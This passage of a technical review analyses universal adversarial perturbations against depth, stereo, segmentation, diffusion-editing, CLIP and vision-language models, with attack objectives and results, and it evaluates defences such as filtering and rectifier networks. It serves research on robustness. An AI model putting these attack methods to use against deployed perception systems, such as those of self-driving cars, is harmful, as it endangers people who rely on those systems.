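With real images, GD-UAP raises the squared relative error about ninefold on ResNet-50 and sevenfold on VGG, far more than with the range prior. But the share of pixels within the threshold falls less with real images than with the range prior, and the generalized fooling rate (GFR) for that metric is also lower.

| Network | Random noise | No prior | Range prior | Training images |
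|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth, VGG | 0.4 | 15.3 | 22.7 | 21.3 |
| Monodepth, ResNet-50 | 2 | 21.3 | 47.6 | 24.3 |

On ResNet-50, giving the attack 10,000 KITTI photographs instead of Gaussian noise halves its GFR. This is the largest exception to the claim that the attack fools models more when it is given more information.

Mopuri and colleagues attribute this to how the errors are distributed. The perturbation made from real images changes the predicted depth of fewer pixels, but by much more. Suppose ten pixels show surfaces 10 metres away. One perturbation makes the network place five of them at 14 metres, and another makes it place one at 50 metres. The first leaves half the pixels within the threshold and gives a squared relative error of 0.8. The second leaves 90% within the threshold and gives an error of 16.

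The squared error also depends on the direction of the mistake. Placing a 10-metre surface at 50 metres adds 160 to the sum for that pixel, while placing it at 2 metres, which is wrong by the same factor, adds only 6.4. RMSE log, another of the six metrics, compares the logarithms of the depths, so it treats the two mistakes alike. On ResNet-50 it is 0.230 for clean images, 0.640 with the range prior and 0.402 with real images, so the range prior can also come first on an error metric. That would make sense if the range prior mostly made surfaces look too close, but the paper doesn't give the direction of those errors.

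For a car, the metrics correspond to different dangers. The researchers observed that the perturbation made from real images often causes the network to miss a nearby object and report a large depth in its place. A pedestrian may cover so few pixels that missing one barely changes the threshold metric. A perturbation that shifts the predicted depth of half the scene by 40% could make the car brake needlessly, and it would score as more damaging on the threshold metric than one that hides a pedestrian.

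The GFR doesn't solve this problem. Mopuri and colleagues proposed it partly because results depend on the metric, and including the metric in its name makes that dependence visible. But the formula needs a highest possible score $R$, and the relative errors and the RMSE have no upper limit, so the GFR can't be computed for the metrics on which perturbations crafted with real images do the most damage. The paper reports a depth GFR only for the threshold metric, where the range prior looks best.

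The GFR for random noise varies by task, which casts doubt on the researchers' further claim that the GFR allows comparison across tasks. Noise gives 8% to 13% on the classifiers, 9% to 14% on the segmentation networks and between 0.4% and 2% on the depth networks. The attack's GFR of 21.3% on the ResNet-50 depth network is more than ten times the noise rate, while its 37.06% on DL-RN101 is about four times. Which network the attack damaged more therefore depends on whether one compares the rates or their ratios to the noise rate, and neither comparison measures how much the damage matters to the user.

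### Stereo depth, with real images

A stereo network estimates depth from two pictures taken side by side. It finds the same point in both and measures how far it has shifted. This shift, called the disparity, is larger for closer points. *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets* (Berger, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) computes a single pair of perturbations, one for each picture, that works on every stereo pair. The method uses real images, so its results give an idea of what data-free methods would have to match.

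The algorithm takes KITTI stereo pairs one at a time. For each pair, it computes how the network's training loss changes with each pixel, adds a small step to the perturbations to raise the loss, and clips them to the budget. Few stereo datasets have a measured depth for every pixel, so the loss compares the network's output for the perturbed pair with its output for the clean pair, as the GFR does.

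The perturbation is a 64 by 64 pixel tile that repeats across the picture. At each step, the algorithm averages the gradients over all copies of the tile, which prevents the pattern from relying on the layout of street scenes, where the road is always at the bottom and the sky at the top. The tiled perturbation worked better on FlyingThings3D, a synthetic dataset with quite different scenes, where it produced wrong disparities on 46.14% of pixels for the network AANet, compared with 36.09% for a perturbation the size of the whole image.

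The table gives the percentage of pixels with a wrong disparity on the KITTI 2015 dataset. The budgets of 0.005 and 0.02 are on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 and 5 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The larger budget is half that of GD-UAP.

| Network | Clean pairs | Own perturbation, budget 0.005 | Own perturbation, budget 0.02 | AANet's perturbation, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.47 | 7.62 | 48.43 | 48.43 |
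| DeepPruner | 1.28 | 8.90 | 52.74 | 52.66 |
| PSMNet | 4.25 | 28.97 | 87.72 | 61.66 |

The last column shows transfer across architectures. AANet's perturbation damages DeepPruner as much as DeepPruner's own does, and it damages both other networks more than it damages AANet. Berger and colleagues suggest that some designs resist better because they explicitly match similar points in the two images. PSMNet, which has no such step, is the easiest to fool. Uniform and Gaussian noise had almost no effect at any budget.

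The perturbations also worked on other data. Berger and colleagues added the KITTI perturbations to image pairs from FlyingThings3D and gave them to versions of the networks trained on Scene Flow, a synthetic collection. When each network received the perturbation computed on the KITTI version of the same design, the average disparity error rose from 1.30 to 9.47 pixels for AANet, from 1.25 to 14.77 for DeepPruner and from 1.27 to 18.88 for PSMNet. The error rose less when the perturbation came from a network of a different design. AANet's perturbation raised it to 6.60 pixels on DeepPruner and 6.86 on PSMNet, and DeepPruner's raised it to 4.49 on AANet.

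The damage varied across the picture. On KITTI 2015, 72.96% of sky pixels and 58.52% of vegetation pixels had wrong disparities, compared with 16.82% for cars and 14.19% for trucks. This is probably because uniform regions have few details to match between the two pictures, so a faint pattern can mislead the networks there. The most common disparity rose from about 2 pixels to about 50, so the networks placed the scene much closer to the camera than it was. In Mopuri and colleagues' single-image test, however, perturbations computed from real images made nearby objects look far away.

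*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), by contrast, tests attacks at four stages of stereo matching under realistic constraints and finds that those that optimise pixels directly transfer poorly, even with access to the network's gradients. These attacks place a visible patch in the scene, whereas the perturbations of Berger and colleagues cover the whole of both images. An attacker who can only put an object by the road can't add faint noise to every pixel, though Berger and colleagues mention a filter on the camera as one way to add it.

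Neither study is data-free. The closest comparison is GD-UAP's Monodepth experiment, which uses one image, a different metric and twice the budget, so comparing the results doesn't show how much the real images contributed.

### A data-free variant against image editors

Researchers have also applied the data-free approach to generative models. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* uses it to compute a universal pattern to protect photographs from editing models.

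The loss is not an over-firing loss. A diffusion model that edits pictures according to a text prompt has cross-attention layers, which connect each part of the picture with the words that describe it. The method feeds the model a jigsaw image with the perturbation added, together with a target word such as "tiger". It then changes the perturbation until the cross-attention outputs match those that a picture of a tiger, which Stable Diffusion generated, produces with the same word:

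$$L_{\text{inj}} = \sum_{\ell} \big\| \text{CA}_\ell(x+\delta,\, t_{\text{tar}}) - \text{CA}_\ell(x_{\text{tar}},\, t_{\text{tar}}) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $\text{CA}_\ell$ is the output of cross-attention layer $\ell$, $x$ is the jigsaw image, and $x_{\text{tar}}$ and $t_{\text{tar}}$ are the target image and word. The full method replaces the jigsaws with 10,000 real images and their captions, and adds a second loss that pushes the model's response away from what the original image shows.

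The researchers computed the perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a budget of 10 and tested them on 500 generated pictures of ten kinds of object. The table reports LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look, so a higher value means the protection disturbed the edit more. The baselines are three earlier methods for protecting single pictures, which the researchers adapted to produce one universal pattern.

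| Editing model | Best adapted baseline | Data-free version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (white-box) | 0.548 | 0.557 | 0.606 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.492 | 0.565 | 0.605 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.579 | 0.597 | 0.660 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.527 |

The data-free version leads the baselines by 0.009 to 0.022 on three of the models. Its larger lead on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists 0.509 instead of 0.565 for what should be the same test.

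The full version does better than the data-free version throughout, by 0.04 to 0.06. The data-free version lacks both the real pictures and the second loss, so these figures don't show how much each contributes. The researchers report a separate test in which real pictures alone improved the result and the second loss improved it further.

Another measure is how closely the edited picture's content resembles the original's. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this similarity is 0.744 without protection, 0.685 with the data-free version and 0.673 with the full one. Adding real pictures and the extra loss makes the drop only about a fifth larger, so jigsaws alone produce most of the effect, as they did for classifiers. But the drop is modest, and its size is weak evidence of whether a person would consider the edit spoiled.

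The researchers also compare the data-free version with methods that compute new noise for every picture and had a larger budget of 16. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the data-free version's LPIPS of 0.557 falls between those of the two best per-picture methods (0.584 and 0.552) and ahead of a third (0.490). One per-picture method needs 212 seconds per picture on a graphics card and another needs 8, whereas a universal pattern only has to be added to the picture.

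Edits of protected pictures resembled edits of the perturbation alone. Zhang and colleagues found that the perturbation also dominates the photograph in classifiers, so this result suggests that the dominance isn't limited to networks that output labels.

The evidence has two gaps. The black-box models all belong to the Stable Diffusion family, so an unrelated editor could behave differently. The main tests on real photographs cover only the full version, so the data-free version's results are for pictures generated by a diffusion model.

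### Current segmentation models

The networks that GD-UAP fooled date from about 2014 to 2017. Recent attacks on segmentation focus on the Segment Anything models (SAM), which outline the object a user indicates with a prompt such as a point or a box. A universal perturbation for SAM has to work for any image and any prompt.

*Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) presents UAP-SAM2, a universal attack on SAM2, the version of SAM that also follows objects through video. The paper finds that existing attacks perform differently on SAM and SAM2, and attributes this to SAM2's reliance on prompts and the links it makes between the content of consecutive frames. UAP-SAM2 divides each frame into regions and gives each a random prompt, so that the pattern doesn't depend on one prompt. It then distorts what the model recognises in the current frame and disrupts the consistency between that frame and the next.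 The paper reports that UAP-SAM2 outperforms earlier attacks by a large margin on six datasets and two segmentation tasks.

SAM3 can also find every object that matches a concept the user names. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) targets the step that predicts whether the concept is present in the image. A perturbation that corrupts this prediction can affect the results for many concepts without having to disturb each object's outline. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) continues this line of work.

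UAP-SAM2 and the attack on SAM3 each use an objective built around a component of one particular model. GD-UAP uses the same loss for every network and requires only a choice of which layers to include, which saves the attacker work. But GD-UAP's results across its own targets, from 80.15% on FCN-Alex to 37.06% on DL-RN101, give reason to expect less from it on larger and newer networks. SAM's image encoder is a vision transformer, and the activation methods barely worked on DeiT III even in the white-box setting. Lee and colleagues' 2025 comparison covers only classifiers, so the improvements from TRM-UAP and PSP-UAP have no counterpart yet in segmentation or depth estimation.

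## Can one unchanged perturbation fool models for different tasks?

GD-UAP fooled segmentation and depth networks with perturbations crafted anew for those networks. Readers often take these results as support for the stronger claim that one pattern transfers between tasks, and the wording in the literature encourages this reading. Mopuri and colleagues write that their perturbations fool networks "independent of the task at hand", and the survey by Zhang and colleagues reports that GD-UAP "also attacks semantic segmentation effectively". Both statements are true of the method, but neither is about a single pattern.

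The transfer tables in the GD-UAP paper cover only classifiers, so they don't show whether a perturbation made for a classifier would fool a segmentation or depth network, or the reverse. The patterns look very different from network to network, although the two VGG classifiers produced similar ones. These visual differences are weak evidence against transfer, since the VGG-16 and GoogLeNet patterns look different and still fool each other's networks on 38% to 47% of images.

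### Shared weights or a general weakness

It is reasonable to expect some transfer because FCN-8s-VGG started as a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and many depth networks start the same way. If the early layers changed little during fine-tuning, a pattern that over-activates them in the classifier should do the same in the segmentation network.

If a pattern computed from a classifier also fools a segmentation network that inherited the classifier's weights, the result would be weak evidence for the method, because the shared weights could explain it. Separating the two explanations requires testing the same pattern, computed from one VGG-16 classifier, on several segmentation networks.

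| Segmentation network | What it shares with the attacked classifier | What damage would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from that classifier | Weights, design, ImageNet training | Any of the three could be the cause |
| Fine-tuned from a separately trained VGG-16 | Design, ImageNet training | The pattern doesn't need the exact weights |
| VGG-16 design, trained from scratch on segmentation | Design | ImageNet training isn't necessary |
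| ResNet design, trained from scratch on segmentation | Nothing specific | The weakness is more general |

The transferred perturbation's rate on each network should also be compared with the rates for random noise and for a perturbation computed on that network. On FCN-8s-VGG, the GFR for mean IoU is 9.24% with noise and 55.04% with GD-UAP's own perturbation under the range prior. If the VGG-16 pattern reached 30%, it would keep (30 − 9.24) / (55.04 − 9.24), or about 45%, of that perturbation's gain over noise. A checkerboard would be a useful third comparison, because regular patterns disturb classifiers even when they are made without using a network.

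The GD-UAP perturbations for all three tasks are public, so running much of this would take little compute. Image size is the main complication. Classifier perturbations are usually 224 by 224 pixels and KITTI images are about 1242 by 375, so the perturbation would need to be enlarged or tiled. Cosine-UAP's VGG-16 perturbation lost 25 to 35 points at other sizes.

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) tested whether noise computed on single images transfers between networks for different tasks, and found that it transferred mostly between networks with the same structure.

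### Data-free patterns against CLIP

*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest test of a data-free pattern, using GD-UAP and TRM-UAP as baselines for its own attack on CLIP models. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing its embedding with those of sentences such as "an image of a dog" and picking the closest. This is called zero-shot classification. CLIP can find the right caption for a picture in the same way.

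One of the GD-UAP patterns came from a segmentation network with a ResNet-152 base and the other from a ResNet-152 classifier. Huang and colleagues added each, unchanged, to the pictures in eight classification datasets and measured the damage to nine CLIP encoders as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{adv}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $s$ is the score on the task, such as accuracy. A fall in accuracy from 70% to 57.5% gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 17.9%. The fooling rate also counts changes from one wrong label to another, so the two can't be compared directly.

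The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over the nine encoders. The second column averages CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (traffic signs), and the third averages the five other datasets, which include ImageNet. The last column gives the ASR for finding captions on COCO.

| Pattern and surrogate | CIFAR and GTSRB | Five other datasets | All eight | Finding captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP, segmentation network | 63.6 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 26.5 |
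| GD-UAP, classifier | 65.5 | 25.8 | 40.7 | 33.7 |
| TRM-UAP, GoogLeNet classifier | 64.3 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 34.9 |
| AdvCLIP, one CLIP encoder | 5.7 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| X-Transfer, one CLIP encoder | 77.8 | 30.8 | 48.4 | 42.3 |
| X-Transfer, 64 CLIP encoders | 91.6 | 66.0 | 75.6 | 71.8 |

In the first row, the most interesting for this question, a pattern from a segmentation network lowers the accuracy of encoders trained on captions. Inherited weights can't explain this, because those encoders learned from pictures and text collected from the web. Seven of the nine encoders are vision transformers, the kind of network against which data-free patterns had been least effective.

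The 34.6% average overstates the pattern's effect, though, because most of it comes from three datasets of mostly tiny images. On the other five, the segmentation pattern reduces CLIP's accuracy by about a sixth and the classifier pattern by about a quarter.

The table has no row for random noise, so it is hard to know how much of the effect any noise would cause. Noise barely lowered the mean IoU of GD-UAP's segmentation networks, and it would probably have little effect on CLIP's accuracy too. AdvCLIP, an earlier attack on CLIP, is a rough substitute for the missing baseline. Its pattern has an ASR of only 3.1%, even though the nine targets include the encoder it came from, so adding a pattern doesn't automatically ruin CLIP's accuracy.

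The origin of the segmentation pattern is also unclear. Mopuri and colleagues attacked a segmentation network based on ResNet-101 but none based on ResNet-152, so Huang and colleagues either computed this pattern with the published code or mislabelled it. Huang and colleagues' list of baseline patterns gives the surrogate for each, but not the budget or prior. If they used GD-UAP's default budget, it was 10, compared with 12 for X-Transfer.

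The transfer here is also from segmentation to classification, while most readers of the stronger claim have in mind transfer from public classifiers to other systems.

Huang and colleagues also tested the patterns on four vision-language models, which connect a CLIP-style image encoder to a language model that writes captions or answers questions about a picture. GD-UAP's ASR averaged 10.1% over 16 combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 3.6% to 25.2%. They report only the better of the two GD-UAP patterns for each combination, so we can't tell from these figures whether the segmentation pattern fooled any of these models.

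### One pattern for many tasks built on CLIP

X-Transfer itself uses real images. It looks for a perturbation that moves the embedding of a picture away from its clean value, on many surrogate encoders at once:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big) \qquad \text{with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le 12$$

Here $f_i$ is surrogate encoder $i$. The loss is almost the same as Cosine-UAP's, but it uses embeddings instead of class scores and ImageNet photographs instead of jigsaws.

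Using 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer picks the $k$ encoders with the highest value of

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of the loss on encoder $i$, $n_i$ counts how often the method has chosen that encoder, and $n$ is the total number of choices. The first term favours encoders that the pattern doesn't fool yet, and the second favours those it has rarely tried. None of the surrogates is also a target.

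This selection rule adds little. With 16 surrogates, it gave an average ASR of 69.2%, compared with 66.9% for encoders chosen at random. The number of surrogates matters far more. The ASR rose from 48.4% with one encoder to 69.2% with 16 and 75.6% with 64. Replacing ImageNet photographs with COCO photographs lowered the 16-encoder result to 65.4%, so the choice of photographs also matters less than the number of surrogates.

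X-Transfer with 64 encoders leads the GD-UAP patterns by 35 and 41 points, and its larger budget explains only part of that lead. Raising the budget from 10 to 16 added about 26 points to PSP-UAP's black-box rate on newer classifiers, so X-Transfer's two extra units might add eight or nine.

With a single surrogate, however, X-Transfer beats TRM-UAP by only two points on the five harder datasets, even though it uses photographs, a CLIP surrogate and probably a larger budget. So using a surrogate trained the same way as the target helped surprisingly little.

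On the vision-language models, the 64-encoder pattern averages an ASR of 38.1% over the same 16 combinations. Its effect varies even between models that share an encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and the pattern lowered their COCO caption scores by 53.3% and 29.6%. BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 also share an encoder, and their scores fell by 64.1% and 28.6%. These two take images of different sizes, so resizing the pattern may explain some of that gap. On VizWiz questions, X-Transfer lowered MiniGPT-4's score by 4.0%, while GD-UAP lowered it by 6.5%.

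Huang and colleagues also list the labels that ViT-L/14 gives to pictures carrying an X-Transfer pattern. On a dataset of dishes, the three most common were cheese plate, grilled cheese sandwich and cheesecake. On a dataset of scenes, the most common was "cheese factory", given to 30.7% of the pictures. Many of these patterns look like buildings to people. The repeated cheese labels look like the dominance that Zhang and colleagues saw in classifiers. This would explain how one pattern can affect several tasks, since a classifier and a language model that rely on the same encoder both receive the features of something like cheese.

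A targeted version tries to make every picture match a sentence the attacker chose. The language models' answers overlapped little with that sentence, with average scores between 9.6 and 17.8 out of 100 on BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words. Huang and colleagues nevertheless say that the answers "closely match" the sentence.

They call the result "super transferability" across data, domains, models and tasks. That is a fair description for systems that use CLIP or its relatives. But all the tasks in the study depend on an encoder trained to match images with text, so the results don't show that the perturbation would spoil a depth map or the output of a segmentation network trained without such an encoder.

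### Segment Anything

A pattern can easily fool a general-purpose encoder without working across tasks. *DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song et al., 2024) computes one pattern that stops the Segment Anything model (SAM) from outlining objects, whatever the picture or prompt. For each training picture, the attack gives SAM ten random prompts and merges the resulting masks into a map of everything SAM would outline. SAM gives object pixels positive values and background pixels negative ones, so the attack lowers the values inside the map and raises them outside it. A second loss, with a tenth of the weight, trains the pattern to change the picture's fine texture while keeping its coarse shapes.

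The attack needed only 100 images at a perturbation budget of 10. With patterns made from the ADE20K scene dataset and single-point prompts, SAM's mean IoU fell from 65.39% to 0.43% on other ADE20K images, and from 77.21% to 5.81% on SA-1B, SAM's training dataset. Patterns made from street scenes worked less well on other datasets, and SAM's mean IoU on COCO was still 22.23%. Even at a budget of 6, the attack lowered mean IoU on ADE20K by more than 45 points.

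The comparison has no random-noise baseline, but it includes five earlier attacks that Zhou and colleagues adapted to produce a single perturbation for SAM. With point prompts, these attacks lowered mean IoU by 0.09 to 13.20 points, while DarkSAM lowered it by 51 to 77 points.

DarkSAM therefore shows that a transformer encoder can be very fragile at the usual budget. It doesn't test transfer between tasks, because every result is for segmentation and the attacker had SAM's weights. Zhou and colleagues report strong transfer to HQ-SAM and PerSAM, but both models reuse SAM's weights, so the test is like attacking a classifier and then trying the perturbation on a segmentation network fine-tuned from it. They warn that the method may not suit ordinary segmentation networks, which output labels.

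### From classifiers to detectors and image restorers

Two older studies did move one pattern between a classifier and a network with a different kind of output. Both used real images.

*Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* computed a pattern on a VGG-16 classifier with 500 Pascal VOC images, using only the labels the network returned. At each step, the method adds or subtracts a thin diagonal line in one colour channel and keeps whichever version fools the classifier on more images, so the result is a pattern of diagonal stripes. The researchers then added the pattern to 64 test images and ran the object detector YOLOv3 on them. It got 35 wrong, missing a horse and a television in plain view. The face detector DSFD missed a baby's face and reported faces on a table and on a girl's hands.

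This is the kind of test the stronger claim needs, because the target has a different design and different training data, but the test is small. The researchers give no error count for clean pictures or random noise, so the 35 out of 64 could include many mistakes that YOLOv3 makes anyway. They limit the total size of the change instead of the largest change to any value. In their other ImageNet tests that size was about 4,000, which in a 224 by 224 colour picture equals a change of about 10 to every value, although some values may change by more. The detector may also be reacting more to the stripes themselves than to anything specific to VGG-16, since stripes made without any network also lower the accuracy of classifiers.

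In *Deep Image Destruction* (2021), Choi, Zhang and colleagues tested 16 networks that turn one picture into another, for example by colouring it, sharpening it or removing noise. They computed universal perturbations at a budget of 16 on these networks and on three classifiers, and tried each perturbation on the other networks. Their damage index for the picture-to-picture networks is the similarity of the clean and perturbed inputs divided by the similarity of the two outputs. If the similarity is 24 decibels for the inputs and 16 decibels for the outputs, the index is 1.5. Random noise, tested at a budget of 8, gives about 1.

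Perturbations transferred between some of these tasks. Perturbations from networks that restyle pictures harmed SRGAN, which enlarges pictures, as much as perturbations from other enlarging networks did. Transfer between picture-to-picture networks and classifiers was weaker in most cases. The exception was a perturbation from DnCNN, a noise remover, which changed almost 50% of the labels predicted by the classifier MobileNetV2. Shared weights can't explain this, because DnCNN doesn't start from a classifier's weights. Classifier perturbations didn't harm DnCNN, which is unsurprising for a network trained to remove noise.

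Choi and colleagues used a budget of 16 and gave no noise rate to compare with the 50% figure. In tests by Naseer and colleagues, Gaussian noise alone changed about a fifth of labels at a budget of 10 and roughly half at 32, so noise at 16 might account for a good part of the DnCNN result.

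## Which defences weaken these perturbations, and at what cost?

Nearly all the networks tested so far received the perturbed image unfiltered. A defender can filter the image first, or build or train the network so that the noise has less effect. These measures usually lower accuracy on clean images too, so the network makes more mistakes even when no one is attacking it.

### Filtering the image

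Mopuri and colleagues tested eight kinds of image transformation on GoogLeNet, two of them at two strengths. The table gives the network's accuracy on clean images after each transformation and the fooling rates of three perturbations, all in per cent.

| Transformation | Clean accuracy | GD-UAP, range prior | GD-UAP, training images | Original method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.74 | 71.44 | 83.54 | 78.5 |
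| Average over ten crops | 70.94 | 54.3 | 66.6 | no figure |
| Gaussian smoothing | 58.12 | 35.62 | 32.66 | 32.78 |
| Median smoothing | 51.78 | 46.98 | 43.96 | 37.02 |
| Bilateral filter | 60.28 | 21.50 | 22.34 | 22.74 |
| 3 bits per value | 63.20 | 61.34 | 72.30 | 69.62 |
| 2 bits per value | 45.50 | 56.76 | 60.50 | 65.40 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 67.50 | 51.22 | 61.38 | 42.62 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 64.16 | 41.84 | 44.62 | 31.40 |
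| Total-variation minimisation | 50.50 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 26.22 |
| Image quilting | 51.30 | 36.12 | 34.80 | 25.84 |

Gaussian smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. If the perturbation adds 10 to one pixel and subtracts 10 from the next, averaging the two cancels it. But smoothing also blurs the outlines and textures that GoogLeNet learned to recognise from sharp photographs, so accuracy falls by almost 12 points.

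The bilateral filter also averages, but gives little weight to neighbours with very different values. In a clear sky, the perturbation makes neighbouring pixels differ by at most 20, so the filter evens them out. It leaves the border between a dark dog and pale snow almost unchanged. This would explain why it reduces fooling more than Gaussian smoothing does and also preserves more accuracy. It still removes faint textures such as fur, which probably accounts for much of the 9.5-point drop in accuracy.

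JPEG compression represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each one, usually most coarsely for the finest patterns. Weak, fine patterns round to zero, which removes much of the perturbation. Lower quality settings remove more of the perturbation but also more detail from the photograph.

Reducing the number of bits hardly helps. With 3 bits, a pixel value can take only eight levels, about 36 apart. A change of 10 disappears in most pixels, but in roughly 27% of them it pushes the value over a rounding boundary and the pixel changes by 36, so the average change is still about 10. With 2 bits, the levels are 85 apart and the same thing happens, but the photograph is much cruder.

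Averaging the network's scores over ten crops is the only transformation that raises accuracy. It requires running the network ten times per image and still leaves a fooling rate of 54.3%.

Several of the filters also remove most or all of the advantage of having training images. Without a defence, GD-UAP's fooling rate is 12 points higher with ILSVRC photographs than with the range prior. After bilateral filtering, total-variation minimisation, quilting or either kind of smoothing, the two rates differ by at most about three points. The photographs seem to improve mainly the fine detail of the perturbation, which these filters destroy.

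Mopuri and colleagues repeated the bilateral and JPEG tests on six classifiers, with perturbations made using the range prior. The bilateral filter lowered the average fooling rate from 69% to 30% and reduced accuracy by 9.7% to 18.2% of its original value. JPEG at quality 50 lowered the fooling rate by 14 to 30 percentage points on four of the networks. For VGG-19 and ResNet-152, the published rates are the same with and without JPEG, which is probably a copying error.

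JPEG also weakens newer perturbations, though not by much. Lee and colleagues tested the PSP-UAP perturbation from ResNet-152 on the five older networks, and JPEG reduced its average fooling rate from 79.3% to 64.1%. The rate fell by 27 points on ResNet-152 itself but by only two on AlexNet.

### Are filters a poor defence?

Mopuri and colleagues conclude that input transformations are poorly suited as a defence because the perturbations still change more than 45% of labels in most of their tests, and the filters that do work lower accuracy unacceptably. The 45% claim holds narrowly for the range-prior perturbation, in six of eleven tests, including one of a learned filter described below. It does not hold for the other three perturbations they tested.

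Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. If the fooling rate compares the filtered clean image with the filtered perturbed one, then with the bilateral filter the perturbation can turn at most 21.50% of images from right to wrong, so GoogLeNet still classifies at least 38.8% of attacked images correctly. Without the filter, only 28.56% of images keep their label, so accuracy under attack can't be much higher than that. The filter therefore gains about ten points or more on attacked images and loses 9.5 on clean ones. It raises overall accuracy once about half of the images are attacked, and possibly well before that, but lowers it when attacks are rare.

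The measured losses in accuracy are probably too high, because GoogLeNet was trained only on unfiltered photographs. A network trained on smoothed images should recover some of the lost accuracy. Mopuri and colleagues say that quilting and total-variation minimisation require such training.

The measured fooling rates are probably too low, because the attacker didn't know about the filters. Gaussian smoothing is a convolution with fixed weights, so an attacker could place it between the perturbation and the network's first layer and run GD-UAP as usual. The optimiser would then favour coarser patterns that survive the blur. JPEG is harder to attack because its rounding blocks the gradient, but an attacker could approximate the rounding with a smooth function. These experiments don't establish the minimum accuracy lost to filtering or the maximum protection it could give.

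### A filter that learns what to remove

In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) put a small convolutional network, the Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN), in front of the classifier to correct its input images. They kept the classifier's weights frozen and trained the PRN so that the classifier would give each perturbed image, once corrected, the same label as the clean version.

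The training perturbations came from the original method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. For each classifier, Akhtar and colleagues computed 25 perturbations at a budget of 10, each with a fooling rate of at least 80%, and kept five for testing. Computing hundreds this way would have taken too long, so they made more by summing randomly weighted copies of the other 20, for a total of 250.

Correcting clean images can lower accuracy by 1–2%, so a separate detector decides whether to use the PRN's correction. It breaks the difference between the PRN's input and output into wave patterns, much as JPEG does, and classifies the result as clean or perturbed.

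Akhtar and colleagues then tested GoogLeNet on images, half of which carried one of the held-back perturbations. With the defence, it kept 96.4% of its clean accuracy. An undefended network would keep roughly 60%, because half the images are clean. When the test perturbations came from VGG-F or CaffeNet, a PRN trained on GoogLeNet's perturbations preserved only 74.8% and 73.8% of clean accuracy, respectively.

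Mopuri and colleagues tested the PRN against perturbations from a different method. On GoogLeNet, the PRN lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 68.90%.

| Perturbation | Fooling rate without PRN | Fooling rate with PRN | Share of fooling removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 78.5% | 21.35% | 73% |
| GD-UAP, no prior | 58.62% | 31.34% | 47% |
| GD-UAP, range prior | 71.44% | 46.60% | 35% |
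| GD-UAP, training images | 83.54% | 52.50% | 37% |

The PRN works far better against the kind of perturbation it was trained on. The tests by Akhtar and colleagues couldn't reveal this, because they used the same algorithm to generate the training and test perturbations. A defender could add GD-UAP patterns to the training set, but would still be unprepared for a method with a different objective. At least five more data-free methods have appeared since GD-UAP. A defence fitted to known attacks needs testing on an attack that its designers left out of training.

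Mopuri and colleagues also write that several simple transformations outperform the PRN, which is true of the fooling rate, but the PRN lowers clean accuracy much less. Subtracting the range-prior fooling rate from clean accuracy gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack, which is 22.3% for both the PRN and JPEG at quality 50. On clean images, the PRN is almost five points more accurate.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend keeping the PRN secret, because an attacker who obtained it could use gradients through both the PRN and the classifier to compute a perturbation against the two together. They expect such perturbations to be stronger and therefore easier for their detector to catch. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, are less optimistic. They cite earlier work in which attackers who knew about a similar defence easily got around it, though that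 work concerned noise made for single images.

### Fixed filters in the first layers

If small errors grow as they pass through a network, one defence is to limit the growth. The Lipschitz constant of a layer $g$ is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\|g(a)-g(b)\|_2 \le K\,\|a-b\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs $a$ and $b$. A change at the input of a stack of layers can grow by at most the product of their constants. Ten layers with a constant of 2 could enlarge it 1,024 times, while ten layers with a constant of 1 can't enlarge it at all.

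Mopuri and colleagues tested this idea on a hybrid network that Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) introduced in *Scaling the Scattering Transform*. Its first stage, the scattering transform, is not learned from data. It filters the image with wavelets, small wave patterns of set sizes and angles, then takes the absolute value of each response and averages it over a small area. To recover detail lost in the averaging, it applies the wavelets once more to the absolute values. The transform has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and is followed by learned ResNet-style layers.

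Oyallon and colleagues report that this design is comparable in accuracy to ResNet-18, a small ordinary network, with the correct label missing from its top five predictions for 11.4% of ILSVRC images.

The gain in robustness was moderate. Mopuri and colleagues added the GD-UAP perturbations from their VGG-13 and ResNet-18 transfer test to the hybrid network's inputs, and the fooling rates were between 25.30% and 39.36%. On average, these rates were 12.5 percentage points lower than when the same perturbations were transferred between VGG-13 and ResNet-18. The reduction ranged from 6.2 points for the VGG-13 perturbation with no prior to 21.5 points for the ResNet-18 perturbation with training images.

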